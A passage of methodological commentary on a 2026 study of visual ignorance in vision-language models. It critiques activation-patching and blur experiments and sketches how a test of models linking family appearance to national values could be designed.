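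Swapping a picture for an altered version is closer to what a value test needs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures from the counting study by Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only six of the altered ones. Yet in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number for an altered picture, a small classifier could identify the true number from the model's middle layers with more than 50 per cent confidence.

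The researchers then copied the activation at the last position of the prompt from the run with the altered picture into the run with the normal picture. Doing this in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. At layer 27 of 36, the shift towards the true count more than tripled, and nearly all of the increase occurred during the attention step. Zhou and colleagues conclude that visual evidence affects the answer only late in the model.

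The method would tend to produce this pattern whether or not that is true. The model writes its answer at the last position, so replacing the final layer's activation there amounts to replacing the answer. In earlier layers, information about the legs could still be held at the image positions, which the swap left unchanged. The jump at layer 27 then shows when the information reaches the last position, but is little evidence of whether the model was using it elsewhere before that.

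The four breakfast drawings would suit this method well. The supporting and opposing pairs contain the same two scenes and differ only in which people have which looks, so a swap between them would transfer the looks and leave the conduct unchanged, apart from editing artefacts. The swap could show which layers carry the information about looks to the answer, but not whether the model associates those looks with particular values or just matches them to the country's name.

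### Answers that survive a blurred picture

Another way to find out whether a model needs a visual detail is to remove it. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines had disappeared. They counted only the answers that stayed the same at every step, which excluded answers that changed and later returned by luck. On average, 32 per cent of answers stayed the same for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6-7B.

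On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, the strongest blur reduced accuracy from 92.7 to 56.8 per cent. However, about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that do not depend on visual detail.

A model that examines the sharp picture properly would produce much the same figures on RePOPE if it said "no" whenever it couldn't make anything out. Every "no" it gave for the sharp picture would still be "no" after blurring, and most would be correct because the object was absent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains.

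In a stronger example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the benchmark's answer was "grains". As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from supposed details of the image to what cows usually eat. The equivalent in a value test would be a model that still chooses the same drawing for Pakistan when the toddler's face is too blurred to make out.

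An evaluator would have to blur looks and conduct separately, because blurring a whole drawing would remove both. A useful extra pair shows two neutral breakfasts with no crying or contentment, one with a Pakistani-looking family and the other with a Swedish-looking family. There is no right answer, so a model that still picks the Pakistani-looking family nearly every time is relying on looks when the drawings give it no better basis for choosing. Only the supporting and opposing pairs can show whether it also does this when the toddler is crying.
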